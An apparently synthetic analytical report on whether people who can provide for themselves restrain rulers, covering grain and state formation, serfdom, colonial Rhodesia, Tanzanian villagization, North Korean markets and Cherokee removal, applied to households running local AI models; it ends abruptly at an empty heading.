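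Free land made all this possible, but it didn't guarantee freedom. Hirschman mentions an older theory that plentiful land encourages slavery. Where anyone can start a farm, nobody will work for a lord voluntarily, so a lord who wants workers has to hold them by force. People's ability to leave can therefore give the powerful a motive to stop them.

Some newer evidence suggests that having nowhere else for people to go helped states to form. *The Origins of States*, a blog post, describes work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who compared the farming potential of each area with that of the land around it. Early states tended to form where good land was surrounded by much poorer land, as in the Nile valley and the Basin of Mexico. Farmers there could escape the tax collector only by accepting a far worse living. In the American Midwest, where one stretch of land was much like the next,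 farmers could move without that loss. The pattern fits Hirschman's account, although rich valleys differ from plains in many other ways.

The stateless peoples split often, which prevented rulers from emerging within the group but did not protect them from outside rulers. Hirschman concludes that they were "no match" for the centralized societies that arose elsewhere, which may have served their members less well but were more powerful.

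### Whether states arose where crops were easy to seize

Scott's point about crops is easier to test, because climate determines much of what people can grow. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that rulers create a food surplus by seizing grain. People who live on cereals harvest them all at once and must store them for the year, so someone can come and take the store. On this view, the population then shrinks until each remaining farmer has enough land to eat and pay the tax. The usual explanation for the first states is instead that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and that this surplus fed kings, soldiers and clerks.

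A small example illustrates their model. Farmers choose between a cereal, which a ruler can tax, and a root crop, which nobody can. In one place the cereal yields 100 and the root crop 80. Farmers switch to roots if the ruler takes more than 20, so the ruler can collect at most 20. In another place the cereal also yields 100 but the root crop yields only 50, so the ruler can collect up to 50. If a state costs 30 per farm to run, it can survive only in the second place, although the cereal yields the same in both.

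The example also shows a kind of leverage. Where a state exists, a decent root crop keeps taxes down even if nobody plants it, because farmers could switch to it. This restrains only a ruler who depends on grain for revenue.

To test the theory, Mayshar and colleagues had to separate the effect of cereals from the effect of good land in general. They also had to allow for rulers who made their subjects grow grain, because grain farming could then be a result of the state rather than its cause. They used United Nations estimates of what each area's climate would yield without irrigation or modern inputs, and calculated how many more calories a hectare of the best cereal would give than a hectare of the best root crop. Rulers could not change this difference, and it helps predict what people actually planted. For ancient times, they also mapped where the wild relatives of today's crops grow,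 as a sign of what early farmers could have domesticated.

| Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,248 societies, mostly from the 19th and early 20th centuries | Cereals as the main crop, against all others | More than one level higher on a five-level scale, from no authority above the village to a large state |
| Territories of present-day countries in AD 450 | Wild relatives of cereals only, against no wild relatives of crops | 0.50 higher on a scale from 0 (tribe) to 1 (state), where the average was 0.38 |
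| 151 countries, AD 1000 to 1950 | A typical-sized (one standard deviation) rise in the advantage of cereals | 0.19 higher on the same scale |
| Map squares in the Old World before AD 400 | Wild relatives of cereals only, against all other squares | 21 percent contained a city, against 1.3 percent |

One level on the first scale separates a large chiefdom from a state. Once the study accounted for cereals, land productivity made no measurable difference. Societies that lived on root crops had about as little hierarchy as societies that did not farm.

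The third row is the most convincing because it compares each country with its own past. After 1500, ships carried maize, potatoes and cassava from the Americas to the Old World, and wheat and rice the other way, which changed the relative value of cereals almost everywhere. Hierarchy increased more where cereals gained more value, and its trend in those places had been no different before 1500. European conquest in the same period could explain part of this increase, and excluding the years in which countries were colonies shrinks the effect by about a third.

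The evidence that seizure was the reason is weaker. The direct data on taxes cover only 56 societies, and Mayshar and colleagues accept that grain could have led to states for other reasons, such as villages needing a leader to manage a shared storehouse or keep trade routes safe. They also don't share Scott's sympathies. In their model, farmers are better off under a state, even a selfish one, than among bandits, who take more and waste more effort taking it. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive root crops "a curse of plenty" because they held back states and, with them, economic development.

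A later test partly supports them. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated that grain usually came before the state. It also came before taxation, although that result rests on only 83 societies. But 14 of the 90 states relied mainly on something other than grain, ten of them on roots or tubers, and most were in tropical Africa. That contradicts Scott's later remark that history records no cassava or yam states. Just over half of the societies without a state also grew grain. Growing grain therefore made a state more likely but not inevitable, and living on roots did not always prevent one.

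How safe a harvest is from officials depends on where it grows as well as on the crop. Maize counts as a cereal in both studies, yet Scott considered it close to the ideal crop for people leaving a state, because it grew on slopes where officials seldom went.

### What historians dispute

Specialists on the region admired Scott's book but doubted much of its history. In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma and the book's most thorough critic, found no Burmese-language sources in Scott's notes and listed a number of errors in dates and terms. Some errors are small, but others affect the argument. Scott thought that early courts could not draw grain or labor from more than about 300 kilometers away, but later Burmese capitals collected large amounts of rice from 700 kilometers away, so distance protected people less than he supposed.

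The main objection is that there is little evidence of people fleeing from the valleys to the hills. *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a blog post on the debate, quotes Lieberman as finding "a rather limited record of displacement and flight" outside central Vietnam. Scott's best case is early nineteenth-century Burma, where so many farmers fled a king's wars and building projects that officials recorded large tracts of abandoned land. Lieberman replies that the source contains no evidence that they went to the hills. Many of today's hill peoples came from China, most of them probably only in the later nineteenth century, and they may well have been escaping a state there rather than the one in the valley below.

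Lieberman also points to Borneo, where people in the interior lived much like the people of Zomia, although no strong lowland state was preying on them. They practiced shifting cultivation, lived in scattered groups and spoke many languages. These habits, which Scott reads as defenses, seem in Borneo to have been ways of living in a forest. Life without a state could also be violent, as hill groups raided one another for slaves and kept many of the captives.

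In a review quoted by a reader of *Zomia reconsidered*, the anthropologist Fredrik Barth raised a different objection, that the book's many brief comparisons with other parts of the world were too unsystematic to support its conclusions.

These criticisms damage Scott's account of why hill people lived as they did more than his account of how that way of life affected tax collectors. Cassava is hard to confiscate whether a farmer planted it to defy the king or because it grew well. Anyone hoping to copy the method mainly needs Scott to be right about its effects, but the critics also weaken the evidence for those. If few people were running away, and some states never seriously tried to reach the hills, then the survival of hill societies is weaker evidence that their defenses worked.

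### Why the account stops around 1945

Scott warns readers in the preface not to apply his argument to the present, writing that it "makes little sense for the period following the Second World War".

Axes and maize helped people move beyond the state's reach, but later technologies helped the state follow them. Railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters took away most of the protection that mountains had given, and Scott was already adding information technology to the list in 2009.

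States also began to want different things. The old kingdoms had more land than people, so they wanted people. Modern governments want secure borders and the timber, minerals and other resources of the hills. Scott describes how they moved loyal, land-hungry settlers from the valleys into the uplands, a policy he calls "engulfment". Growing root crops and living in scattered hamlets made hill people hard to tax or put to work, but it could not keep settlers or mines off their land.

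The date is approximate. Scott reports that in the 1980s many Burmese peasants secretly grew banned sweet potatoes because the military government was buying up other crops at very low prices. This worked because the government still wanted their harvest. People who live apart from a state that runs on AI would more likely face the newer kind of state interest, in land and energy.

### What a household with local AI can keep out of reach

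A self-providing household's AI model is even harder to confiscate than cassava. If officials took the disk that holds it, thousands of identical copies would remain elsewhere, and nobody could recall them. The users of a downloaded model are also headless in Scott's sense, because they have no chief whom a government could command. By contrast, the American government could restrict Anthropic's models by giving an order to one company.

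The rest of the household is much easier to find. The table shows what a state could in principle see in a country with ordinary property records and bank payments.

| What the household has | What outsiders can see | What a ruler could take |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Little, once it is on a home disk | The disk, but not the other copies |
| Practical skills | Only the results | Nothing, without the person |
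| Computer and spare parts | Records of the sale, payment and delivery | The machine, which the household can't rebuild |
| Solar panels and battery | The panels, from the air or the street, and any permit or grid connection | The equipment, or a yearly charge on it |
| Land and buildings | Almost everything, in land registers, maps and aerial photographs | All of it, or a yearly tax |
| Vegetables and eggs | The garden and the hens | Little that is worth the trip |

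The safest items are worth the least money, since the model's advice saves a household only about 2 percent of its budget. A household that kept its model but lost its land and equipment would go hungry, however good the advice.

A garden shares some of the advantages of a hill farm, since a few sacks of potatoes and some lettuces are not worth carrying off. But modern governments rarely tax harvests. They tax land, wages and purchases, and the owner owes property tax whatever the garden grows.

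Of these methods, mobility is the hardest for a self-providing household to copy. A Kachin farmer could leave because the next hillside was free and he had nothing to abandon except a clearing. A family that has put $40,000 into solar panels, a greenhouse and a workshop is more like the Shan rice grower, who had too much invested in one place to go. The more it builds so that it can live without the state, the more it loses by moving away. It can take the battery and the computer, but there is hardly any unclaimed land left, and it will need new parts from the same few chip makers wherever it settles.

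#### Cheaper counting

The cost of paperwork also protected hill people. A colonial official in Burma wrote that his colleagues would think it "a sheer waste of energy" to count the houses or even the villages in the hills. Officials could have found these people, but the search would have cost more than they could collect.

AI lowers the cost of assessing what a household produces. Suppose a tax on home production would bring in $50 a year from each smallholding, but sending an inspector to value the garden and the panels costs $100. The government leaves smallholders alone. If software can make the same estimate for $1 from aerial photographs and sales records, the tax would net $49 per household. The photographs and records already existed, and only the labor of going through them had kept the tax collector away. A model that can recognize plants could fairly easily identify the sixty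 crops on a hillside, which no clerk could once have done.

The law may forbid such searches, and a government that can see everything may still choose to leave people alone. Rich countries have long known where almost everyone lives. Smallholders there, like the family with the deed, are protected mainly by rules and courts rather than by being hard to find.

Even after a state found a hill farmer's potatoes, soldiers had to dig them up to seize them, and the tedium of that work was the farmer's last defense. In Barber's plan, field robots do the digging for the household. Robots that can do this could also dig up the crop for a tax collector.

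## What rulers have done to people who could live without them

Rulers have considered whether workers, harvests and whole territories were worth the effort of taking them. Even a tax collector with robots to dig up potatoes would leave a patch alone if the potatoes were worth less than the trip. Clark and colleagues' game, which ends when the citizen leaves, does not include this comparison.

### One more move for the ruler

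This report extends Clark and colleagues' model by letting the ruler act again after people have left. R is what the ruler would gain by taking what they hold or by forcing them to work. K is what the ruler would lose by doing so, including spending on soldiers, officials, court cases and compensation, as well as lost votes. The ruler leaves them alone only while R is below K.

The loyalty value, L, does not affect this decision, because the ruler lost it when the people left. A family whose work nobody needs may farm a dry hillside undisturbed for generations, then lose the land within a year of someone finding lithium under it.

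The extra move also changes what happens earlier. The household with the small plot, which had an L of 1.5 and an exit payoff of 0.2, was safe because it could threaten to leave. If the ruler could profitably take 0.7 from it after it left, that threat would no longer be credible, and the ruler could seize the benefit without losing the household's cooperation.

A better-equipped household, with an exit payoff of 0.9, would still leave, since it would have 0.2 left. But its threat is weaker than before. When it leaves, the ruler gets the benefit, worth 1, plus R − K, and therefore holds back only if L is above 1 + R − K. If the household's land is worth 1.2 to the ruler and costs 0.3 to take, L has to be above 1.9, where anything above 1 used to be enough. (The land can be worth more to the ruler than the household loses, for example if it would earn more from servers than from beans.)

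A ruler who wants people's labor has to stop them from leaving or bring them back, but a ruler who wants their land would prefer them to leave.

### Labor: why free land could lead to serfdom

Hirschman mentioned the theory that plentiful land encourages slavery. The economist Domar set out the reasoning in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). If a man can clear a plot and grow 100 sacks of grain by himself, nobody can hire him for less, and a landlord who pays him 100 gains nothing. Giving landlords all the land doesn't help them much, because they compete for scarce workers until wages rise to almost 100. But if the government forbids peasants to move, a landlord can leave each one 50 sacks to live on and keep the other 50. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three.

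Russian peasants were free before 1550 but were serfs a hundred years later. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden. It couldn't support its army from taxes, so it gave military servants land to live off. In 1552 it began to conquer the Volga valley, and peasants left the old estates for better soil there. The military landholders pressed the government to stop them, and over time it did. Villages also objected to people leaving, because each village owed its taxes jointly and those who stayed had to cover the missing shares. Neighbors today might similarly object to families who stop paying into a public system.

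Free land did not always have this effect. The American North had plenty of it and became a region of family farms. In England, the Black Death of 1348 made workers scarce, yet serfdom did not return. Domar suggests that the landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer published much the same theory in 1900. Domar criticizes him for treating free land as both necessary and sufficient for slavery and for ignoring the role of government. He admits that his own model can't predict what a government will do. Historians have strongly criticized the model, but Klein and Ogilvie tested it on Bohemia and found that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom there, alongside politics.

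After Britain abolished slavery, most freed people in Jamaica, Trinidad and British Guiana left the plantations to farm spare land, according to *Colonial Labour Policy and Rhodesia* (MacKenzie, 1974). Visitors found many of them better off. In Barbados and St. Kitts, which had no spare land, the planters had all the workers they wanted. Elsewhere, planters brought in workers from India on fixed contracts to replace the freed people who had left. More than half a million people left India under this system between 1842 and 1870, most of them for Mauritius, where the arrivals of 1843 cut wages by two-thirds.

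### Southern Rhodesia: a tax payable only in money

The British company that took over Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) in the 1890s needed workers for its mines, but African farmers had little reason to work there. In 1902 the president of the Bulawayo Chamber of Mines reckoned that Africans grew over 90 percent of the country's grain. *Labour Supplies in Historical Perspective* (Arrighi, 1970) reports that they earned about £350,000 in 1903 by selling grain, livestock and other produce. Contemporaries estimated that earning the same money in wages took about three times the effort.

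Colonial officials often blamed laziness for people's reluctance to work for wages. Earl Grey, the Colonial Secretary from 1846, thought that people in the tropics lived too comfortably to want wages, and he spread direct taxes around the empire as a remedy. Southern Rhodesia had charged 10 shillings a hut since 1894. According to Hansard (1902), the government confirmed in Parliament in April 1902 that the tax would change to 10 shillings for each adult in the hut, and that it expected to raise £105,000 a year.

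A money tax makes a self-sufficient farmer sell something, but the farmer can sell crops instead of labour. Suppose a couple harvest 20 sacks of grain, eat 15 and sell 5 at 4 shillings each. They earn 20 shillings, which pays the tax for both of them, and neither has to work for anyone else. Rennie, in *White farmers and labour tenants*, describes the growth of African commercial farming as partly a way to pay the tax without working for others. The farmers' sales in 1903 came to more than three times the expected tax, so the tax alone could not have sent most of them to the mines.

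Now suppose the couple lose a quarter of their land. They harvest 15 sacks, eat them all and still owe 20 shillings. In 1906 surface work at a mine paid 20 to 25 shillings a month, so one of them has to work there for most of a month. If they keep the land but the price of grain halves, they are 10 shillings short and one of them has to work there for about two weeks. The family can still feed itself in both cases.

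Africans lost land and markets over the next twenty years. A 1908 law limited white landowners to 40 African families for every 1,500 acres, which caused many Africans to leave that land. MacKenzie reports in *Chartered Africans* that by 1916 the government had reduced the reserves, the areas set aside for Africans, by a net total of more than a million acres. The remaining land was more remote and had poorer resources. Meanwhile, white farmers were taking over more of the grain market. Between 1916 and 1925, the reserves became so crowded with people and cattle that employers had more workers than they needed.

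Wages did not rise as they normally would when workers are scarce. After a financial crisis in 1903, the mines combined to hold wages at roughly what one worker needed to live on, plus a little for his family. Real wages were lower in 1922 than in 1904, even though workers had mostly been scarce for the previous fifteen years. Employers also recruited migrants from poorer territories to the north to keep local wages down. In slumps, they preferred these migrants to local men because they could control them more easily. Arrighi concludes that politics did more than the market to create the supply of cheap labor.

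For perhaps twenty years, self-sufficiency let Rhodesian farmers refuse the worst jobs or walk to better-paid ones in South Africa, but it did not protect the land that made refusal possible. Arrighi's account of what followed may be too bleak, since other historians think African farming survived the settlers' policies and advanced after the Second World War. Rhodesia was also unusual. Dunaway (2010), in *Nonwaged peasants in the modern world-system*, argues that between 1890 and 1930 African households joined the world economy mainly by supplying unpaid labor while living from their own farms, rather than by earning wages.

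### The property tax on a self-sufficient home

A modern property tax also has to be paid in money, though it is meant to fund schools and roads rather than to recruit miners. Take the family that owns its plot and clears $7,000 a year from it, in a district where companies have pushed up yearly rents from $1,500 to $15,000. If land sells for twenty times its yearly rent, the plot's value has risen from $30,000 to $300,000. A 1 percent tax then rises from $300 to $3,000, although the plot produces no more food. To pay it, the family has to sell food to people who have money.

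In Rhodesia, mine owners were eager to hire a farmer who had run out of crops to sell. In an economy that runs on AI, the family might find nobody who wants its labor and few people with money who want its vegetables. The same kind of tax that drove Rhodesian farmers into wage work would then drive this family off its land, even if no official intended it.

Legislators can prevent it, and to some extent they have. American states generally tax farmland on its value for farming, which would spare the family most of the increase. But the relief may come with conditions. New Jersey requires at least $1,000 of sales a year from the first five acres, so a family that eats everything it grows doesn't qualify.

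The courts have also limited what officials can take from people who fall behind on property taxes. Geraldine Tyler, a woman in her nineties, owed Hennepin County in Minnesota about $15,000, most of it penalties and costs. The county sold her apartment for $40,000 and kept all the money. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously sided with her. Owners in her position can now claim the surplus from the sale, but they still lose the home.

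### Crops: villages by order in Tanzania

In the 1970s, Tanzania's government needed crops to export and food for its towns, but its farmers could manage without the government. The political scientist Goran Hyden called them an "uncaptured peasantry". Staudt summarizes the idea in *Beyond Ujamaa in Tanzania*, a review of Hyden's 1980 book. The farmers were short of labor, not land, and they grew their own food, so neither the state nor private business could easily make them do anything. Hyden thought the country could not develop until somebody captured them.

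Land was plentiful. Mapolu, in *Tanzania*, puts the average at about 17 hectares per rural household, though much of the country is hard to live in. Smallholders farmed only 5 percent of the land and moved often. When the price of cotton or coffee was too low, they could go back to growing food for themselves. This had already frustrated colonial officials.

President Julius Nyerere wanted Tanzania's peasants to form co-operative villages, called *ujamaa* ("familyhood"), and at first insisted that joining be voluntary. *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (Coulson, 1975) quotes an early paper in which he says that if only 7 in a group of 20 decide to go ahead, the village should start with those 7. By 1974 the approved size was 300 to 500 families, and joining was no longer voluntary.

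| Date | People in the new villages | Number of villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 531,000 | 1,956 |
| 1974 | about 2 million | 5,628 |
| After a year of compulsion | about 9 million | 6,384 |
| 1977 | more than 13 million | about 7,300 |

By 1977, nine in ten rural people lived in the villages. The government said it could supply schools, clinics and piped water only to people who lived close together. Mapolu thinks the real purpose was to let officials supervise what people grew. Both may be true, since it is easier to run a clinic and to inspect crops when people live in a large village. In some places officials used violence, and some of the sites were unsuitable for farming.

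The government did not get the harvests it wanted. Mapolu reports that output fell in many places and that grain imports rose to about half a million tons a year, and cites Coulson's finding that rainfall does not explain the food shortages. But Mapolu also reports 5 percent yearly growth in food crops between 1972 and 1980, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Moving people seems to have given officials control over where they lived, but much less over how hard they worked. Being able to feed themselves had let farmers ignore the price of cotton, but it did not stop officials from moving them out of their houses.

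Two critics of Hyden doubt that such farmers were ever that independent. Mamdani points out in *A Great Leap Backward* that they still had to buy hoes, salt, soap and medicine and pay compulsory taxes. In a study of northern Uganda, poorer families owned 4.26 acres on average but could cultivate only 1.92, because they had only 1.7 hoes for 2.6 workers. A household with land but no working computer or pump might be in a similar position.

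Staudt objects that Hyden writes as if all peasants were men, although women grew most of the food. She quotes a Zambian farmer on a wife whose husband gives her 20 kwacha whether the family sells a hundred bags of maize or three hundred. A household can be independent of the state while some of its members depend heavily on another member. The exit payoff in the game does not show this dependence because it is a single number for the whole household.

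The villages also affected what people later asked of their government. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) compared Tanzanians who were of primary school age during the policy with people slightly too old or too young, across districts where officials had moved more or fewer people. About two decades after the policy ended, those who had gone to school under it in heavily resettled districts identified more with the nation than with their ethnic group. They were also more willing to respect the state's authority, approved more of one-party rule and demanded less democratic accountability.

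Carlitz and colleagues attribute most of this to political lessons in the new village schools, since resettlement had little effect on people who were not of school age at the time. If they are right, the policy weakened people's political voice as well as their ability to exit. The effect on voice may depend on the teaching. They note that sustained conflict followed in Ethiopia and Mozambique, which also moved millions of people into villages.

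### North Korea: markets without political freedom

North Koreans had to learn to live without their government because it had stopped feeding them. Until the 1990s, most townspeople ate state rations. The ration system broke down after Soviet aid ended, and floods in 1995 made the shortage worse. The researchers Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate that between 600,000 and a million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population, died in the famine. Survivors planted hillsides, gathered wild food and traded in mostly illegal markets.

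These markets kept people alive and became permanent. In a South Korean government survey published in 2024, more than seven in ten respondents who had left the North between 2016 and 2020 said they had never received rations. People who leave may not be typical, but other evidence also suggests that most families came to rely on trade.

The government survived too. It tolerated the markets while it had nothing to offer in their place, and it profited from them. Researchers at CSIS, an American think tank, counted 436 official markets in 2018 and estimated that the government collected about $57 million a year from them in fees and taxes. The markets may also have helped the government because people who could buy rice had less need to demand it from officials.

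The North Korean government also tried repeatedly to take back control. In 2005 it banned private grain sales and attempted to revive rationing. In November 2009 it replaced the currency at a rate of 100 old won to one new won, and at first let each household exchange only 100,000 old won, worth roughly $30 to $40 at the black-market rate. Traders lost most of the savings they held in won. Prices then rose so fast, and people were so angry, that the government had to reopen the markets within a few months.

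The North Korean government had more success against the markets after 2020. It closed the border with China during the pandemic, and Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that the government had added hundreds of kilometers of fencing and almost stopped informal trade. It also set up its own grain shops and restricted the sale of rice and corn in markets. In the extended game, K was high in 2009, when the government had no way to feed people without the markets, and closing the border lowered it. The markets protected people from starvation, but they never protected savings from the state or gave anyone a vote.

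### Land: the removal of the Cherokee

Domar expected forced labor to stop being worthwhile once workers became plentiful, because wages would fall toward subsistence, a free worker would cost hardly more than a slave, and land would become the asset worth owning. AI workers could have the same effect. If wages fell as far as Barnett fears, a ruler would gain very little by making smallholders work. The ruler would then see them mainly as occupants of their land, as the state of Georgia saw the Cherokee.

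The Cherokee fed and governed themselves in the southern Appalachians, in parts of what are now Georgia, Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina. In 1826 the Cherokee writer Elias Boudinot, raising money for a printing press, told American audiences that the nation had 22,000 cattle, 2,943 plows, 31 gristmills and 18 schools. The nation adopted a written constitution in 1827. Its richest families ran plantations with slaves, much as their white neighbors did. About 16,500 Cherokee lived in the East in 1835.

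Georgia had no use for the Cherokee as workers and collected no taxes from them. It wanted their land for farming and, from about 1829, for gold. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for tribes' land in the East. Georgia extended its laws over Cherokee territory, surveyed it and gave it to white citizens by lottery. The winners received fields that Cherokee families had already cleared, so the work that had made these families self-sufficient also gave others more to gain by removing them.

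The Cherokee opposed this mainly through the courts. In March 1832, the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokee, and the lottery went ahead that autumn.

In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees, including Boudinot, signed a treaty giving up all the eastern land for $5 million, without authority from the Cherokee government. The elected chief, John Ross, protested with a petition of about 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by one vote. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen rounded up most of the Cherokees who remained. The usual estimate is that 4,000 died in the camps and on the way to present-day Oklahoma, though historians' figures vary widely.

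About a thousand Cherokee stayed in North Carolina, where their descendants still live. Some hid in the mountains, and others already lived outside the Cherokee Nation's borders, along the Oconaluftee River, on steep land that few settlers wanted. William Holland Thomas, a white merchant they had adopted, argued their case in Washington and bought land for them in his own name. For these people R was low, and Thomas helped raise K.

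### If a ruler wants land and doesn't need people

A government that ran on AI would most resemble Georgia if it mainly wanted land, energy and computing hardware. Russia and Rhodesia needed workers and Tanzania needed crops, but it would need neither, or at least not from smallholders. It might share North Korea's wish to control what people do, particularly if they run AI models that nobody supervises.

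The three differ in how much they expose a household. A typical set of home solar panels might produce 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. A 1,000-megawatt data center running year-round would need the output of almost 880,000 such homes' panels, so a government would do better to build its own solar farms than to collect panels from roofs. If it were short of chips, it could divert new ones at the few companies that make them, and households would keep the computers they have but be unable to replace them. But solar farms and data centers need sites, so a government that needs more energy or computing power also needs more land.

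#### Cost

Even land may be safer than it was in Georgia, because a data center, unlike a gold mine, can go in many places. If a company can buy a suitable site ten miles away from a willing seller, taking a family's plot saves it only the difference in cost between the two sites. That difference may be less than the cost of a year-long legal dispute with the family. It grows as the good sites fill up, or if the family's plot is beside the only power line with spare capacity.

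#### Law

Legal protection works partly by raising K. Suppose that a family's plot would sell for $300,000, is worth $310,000 to the government, and costs $20,000 to clear. If the government has no duty to pay compensation, K is $20,000 and it takes the plot. If it has to pay the market price, K is $320,000 and it leaves the plot alone. But if the plot is worth $400,000 to the government, it takes the plot either way. With compensation, the family then has money to live on but can no longer provide for itself, at least on that land.

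In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment plan, provided it paid them. The decision was so unpopular that more than forty states tightened their laws on such takings. That is encouraging, but the states acted because homeowners could vote. The Cherokee could not vote, and when the Court ruled in their favor in 1832, no one was willing to enforce the ruling.

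#### Conscience

Many Americans thought removal was wrong. Women organized a national petition campaign against it, and two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, went to prison in Georgia for defying its laws on Cherokee land. The Removal Act passed the House by 102 votes to 97, so three changed votes would have defeated it. Moral objections therefore nearly stopped a policy that offered its supporters a great deal of land.

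They also affected some of the people who had to carry out the policy. General John Wool, whom the army sent to Cherokee country in 1836, found the work so distasteful that he asked for another post, and the army replaced him. A government with automated soldiers would not need to find a replacement, so any refusal would have to come from the officials who give the orders or the voters who can remove them.

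## When withdrawal has pressed rulers and when it has relieved them

Georgia wanted only land from the Cherokee, so they could not press it by withholding anything else. Other rulers have depended on things that people could take away, such as money, skills or careful work in the rice fields. In the game between ruler and citizen, exit restrains only such rulers. The historical record mostly fits this, although some rulers who badly needed their people stopped them from leaving.

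### Wealth that can hide or move

The hope that exit would restrain rulers began with money. For most of European history, wealth meant land and buildings. Trade added ships, company stocks and bills of exchange, written payment orders that a merchant could send abroad. The French philosopher Montesquieu thought that the bill of exchange had improved government. Hirschman's 1978 essay quotes him as saying that the richest trader now had "only invisible wealth". In his view, a king could no longer seize this wealth by sudden decree, so he had to govern more wisely than he might have intended.

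Adam Smith explained why merchants' capital was hard to tax. Anyone can find out how much land a person owns, and the land can't be moved. The size of a merchant's capital is usually a secret. If officials ask too many questions, the merchant can move the capital to another country, ending the work it paid for at home. Governments therefore relied on loose estimates.

*A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), by the political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, offers a theory of why rulers bargain with taxpayers who can hide or move their wealth. Suppose merchants keep goods worth £1,000 in a kingdom, and the king taxes the goods at 20 percent. If he spends the money on a war the merchants dislike, they hide or ship out £400 worth, and he collects £120. If he lets them help decide how to spend it, they leave everything in place,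 and he collects £200. Consulting them earns him an extra £80, so he does it unless deciding alone is worth more to him than that. Landowners can't hide or move their fields, so they pay £200 on £1,000 of land either way, and the king has no such reason to consult them.

Bates and Lien found support for this in medieval England, where kings who wanted to tax movable property sought the consent of assemblies. Landowners also won concessions, but barons with soldiers could press kings by force.

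Owners of movable wealth can also move it elsewhere to oppose policies that most people want. Hirschman observed that capital often left countries whose governments planned to tax the privileges of the rich or share the gains from growth more equally, which made reform more costly. He thought large countries suffered less from this because their capitalists had nowhere comparable to go, so they stayed, argued for their interests in public and made some concessions.

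In a recent dispute of this sort in Denmark, a business report scaled up Norway's experience to predict how many people a proposed wealth tax would drive out. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) argues that neither the Norwegian data nor the wider research supports that calculation, and calls the proposal mild by international standards. But it also models departures as contagious, with each one making others more likely. If that is right, politicians have some reason to worry even about a mild tax.

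### Two governments that were losing their people

Ireland's government responded to emigration much as Hirschman expected a firm to respond to lost customers. People had long described Irish emigration as a safety valve that relieved poverty and discontent. It surged after the Second World War, mostly from the countryside to British cities, and between 1956 and 1961 about 15 people in every thousand left each year. The Irish began to speak of a country with "blood running out of its veins". Political parties drew up economic plans, emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, and in 1958 the country adopted a national plan without opposition.

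The plan attracted foreign capital and new industry, and emigration fell considerably in the 1960s. Hirschman leaves open how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to Britain's weakening economy, which offered fewer jobs. Either way, emigration had changed government policy. The government needed people as workers and taxpayers, and many feared that the nation would not survive without them. The people who stayed also played a part by making emigration an election issue.

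East Germany had much the same problem in the same decade. According to *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025), a study of East German emigration policy, about 250,000 people a year left for West Germany in the first years after the country's founding. Most were young and well educated. The government made leaving illegal in 1952 and fenced the border with West Germany, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin until it built the Wall in August 1961. Emigration then fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year, and most of those allowed to leave were retired, sick or disabled.

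Ireland's government wrote a plan and East Germany's built a wall, though both needed the people who were leaving. They differed in how easily they could keep people in. An Irish government that closed the route to Britain would have faced furious voters at the next election, whereas East Germany's rulers held no free elections and had Soviet troops behind them. Russian landholders also chose to prevent exit, by having peasants bound to their estates. Exit therefore presses a ruler to behave better only if the ruler needs what is leaving and cannot easily stop it.

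### Vietnamese farmers who worked for themselves first

In *The Power of Everyday Politics* (2005), the political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet describes how Vietnamese farmers put pressure on their government without moving away. By the late 1960s, roughly nine in ten farming households in North Vietnam belonged to co-operatives, which pooled their members' land and animals. The government relied on the co-operatives to supply cheap rice for the army and the towns. Each household kept a small plot for its own use, and these plots together made up about 5 percent of the land.

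The co-operatives paid members in work points, mostly for completing tasks, and later divided the harvest according to the points. This gave people little reason to work carefully. If an extra hour of weeding on the collective field produced 10 kilograms of rice for 100 households to share equally, the household that did the weeding would get 100 grams. An hour on its own plot might produce only 5 kilograms of food, but the household would keep all of it. Many households did the collective work quickly and badly, saved their manure and energy for their own plots, and moved the edges of those plots outward when they could.

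Officials could see whether people turned up, but they couldn't easily tell whether each person had planted the seedlings well. Some local leaders gave up and quietly let families farm parts of the collective land on their own in return for a fixed delivery. Vietnam's national leadership condemned these arrangements in the 1960s. In 1981 it allowed a version of them nationwide, and in 1988 it made the household the basic unit of farming again. In 1989, after years of importing food, Vietnam exported more than a million tons of rice.

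Kerkvliet argues that ordinary behavior like this, without an organized opposition, did much to end collective farming. There were other causes too. China cut off its aid in 1978, Soviet help was shrinking by the late 1980s, and China had already returned its own fields to families. The process took more than twenty years, and farmers were poor for most of that time.

Tanzania's government had also found that it could move farmers but couldn't make them work hard. In Vietnam the policy actually changed, and this is the best example here of self-provision giving people leverage. Household plots kept families fed while the collective fields did badly, but the farmers had only partly withdrawn. They still grew the country's rice and could offer to grow more under better rules. A family that lived entirely off its own plot, with no access to the other fields, would have had nothing to offer.

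### Whether leaving weakens the people who stay

A country may lose its reformers to emigration, as Hirschman's railway lost its angriest customers to trucks. Hirschman thought this had happened across Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He wrote that the ships to America carried "many actual or potential anarchists and socialists, reformers and revolutionaries". In 1778, the French statesman Turgot had instead expected that an asylum in America would force European governments to be just, because their subjects could leave.

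#### Italy

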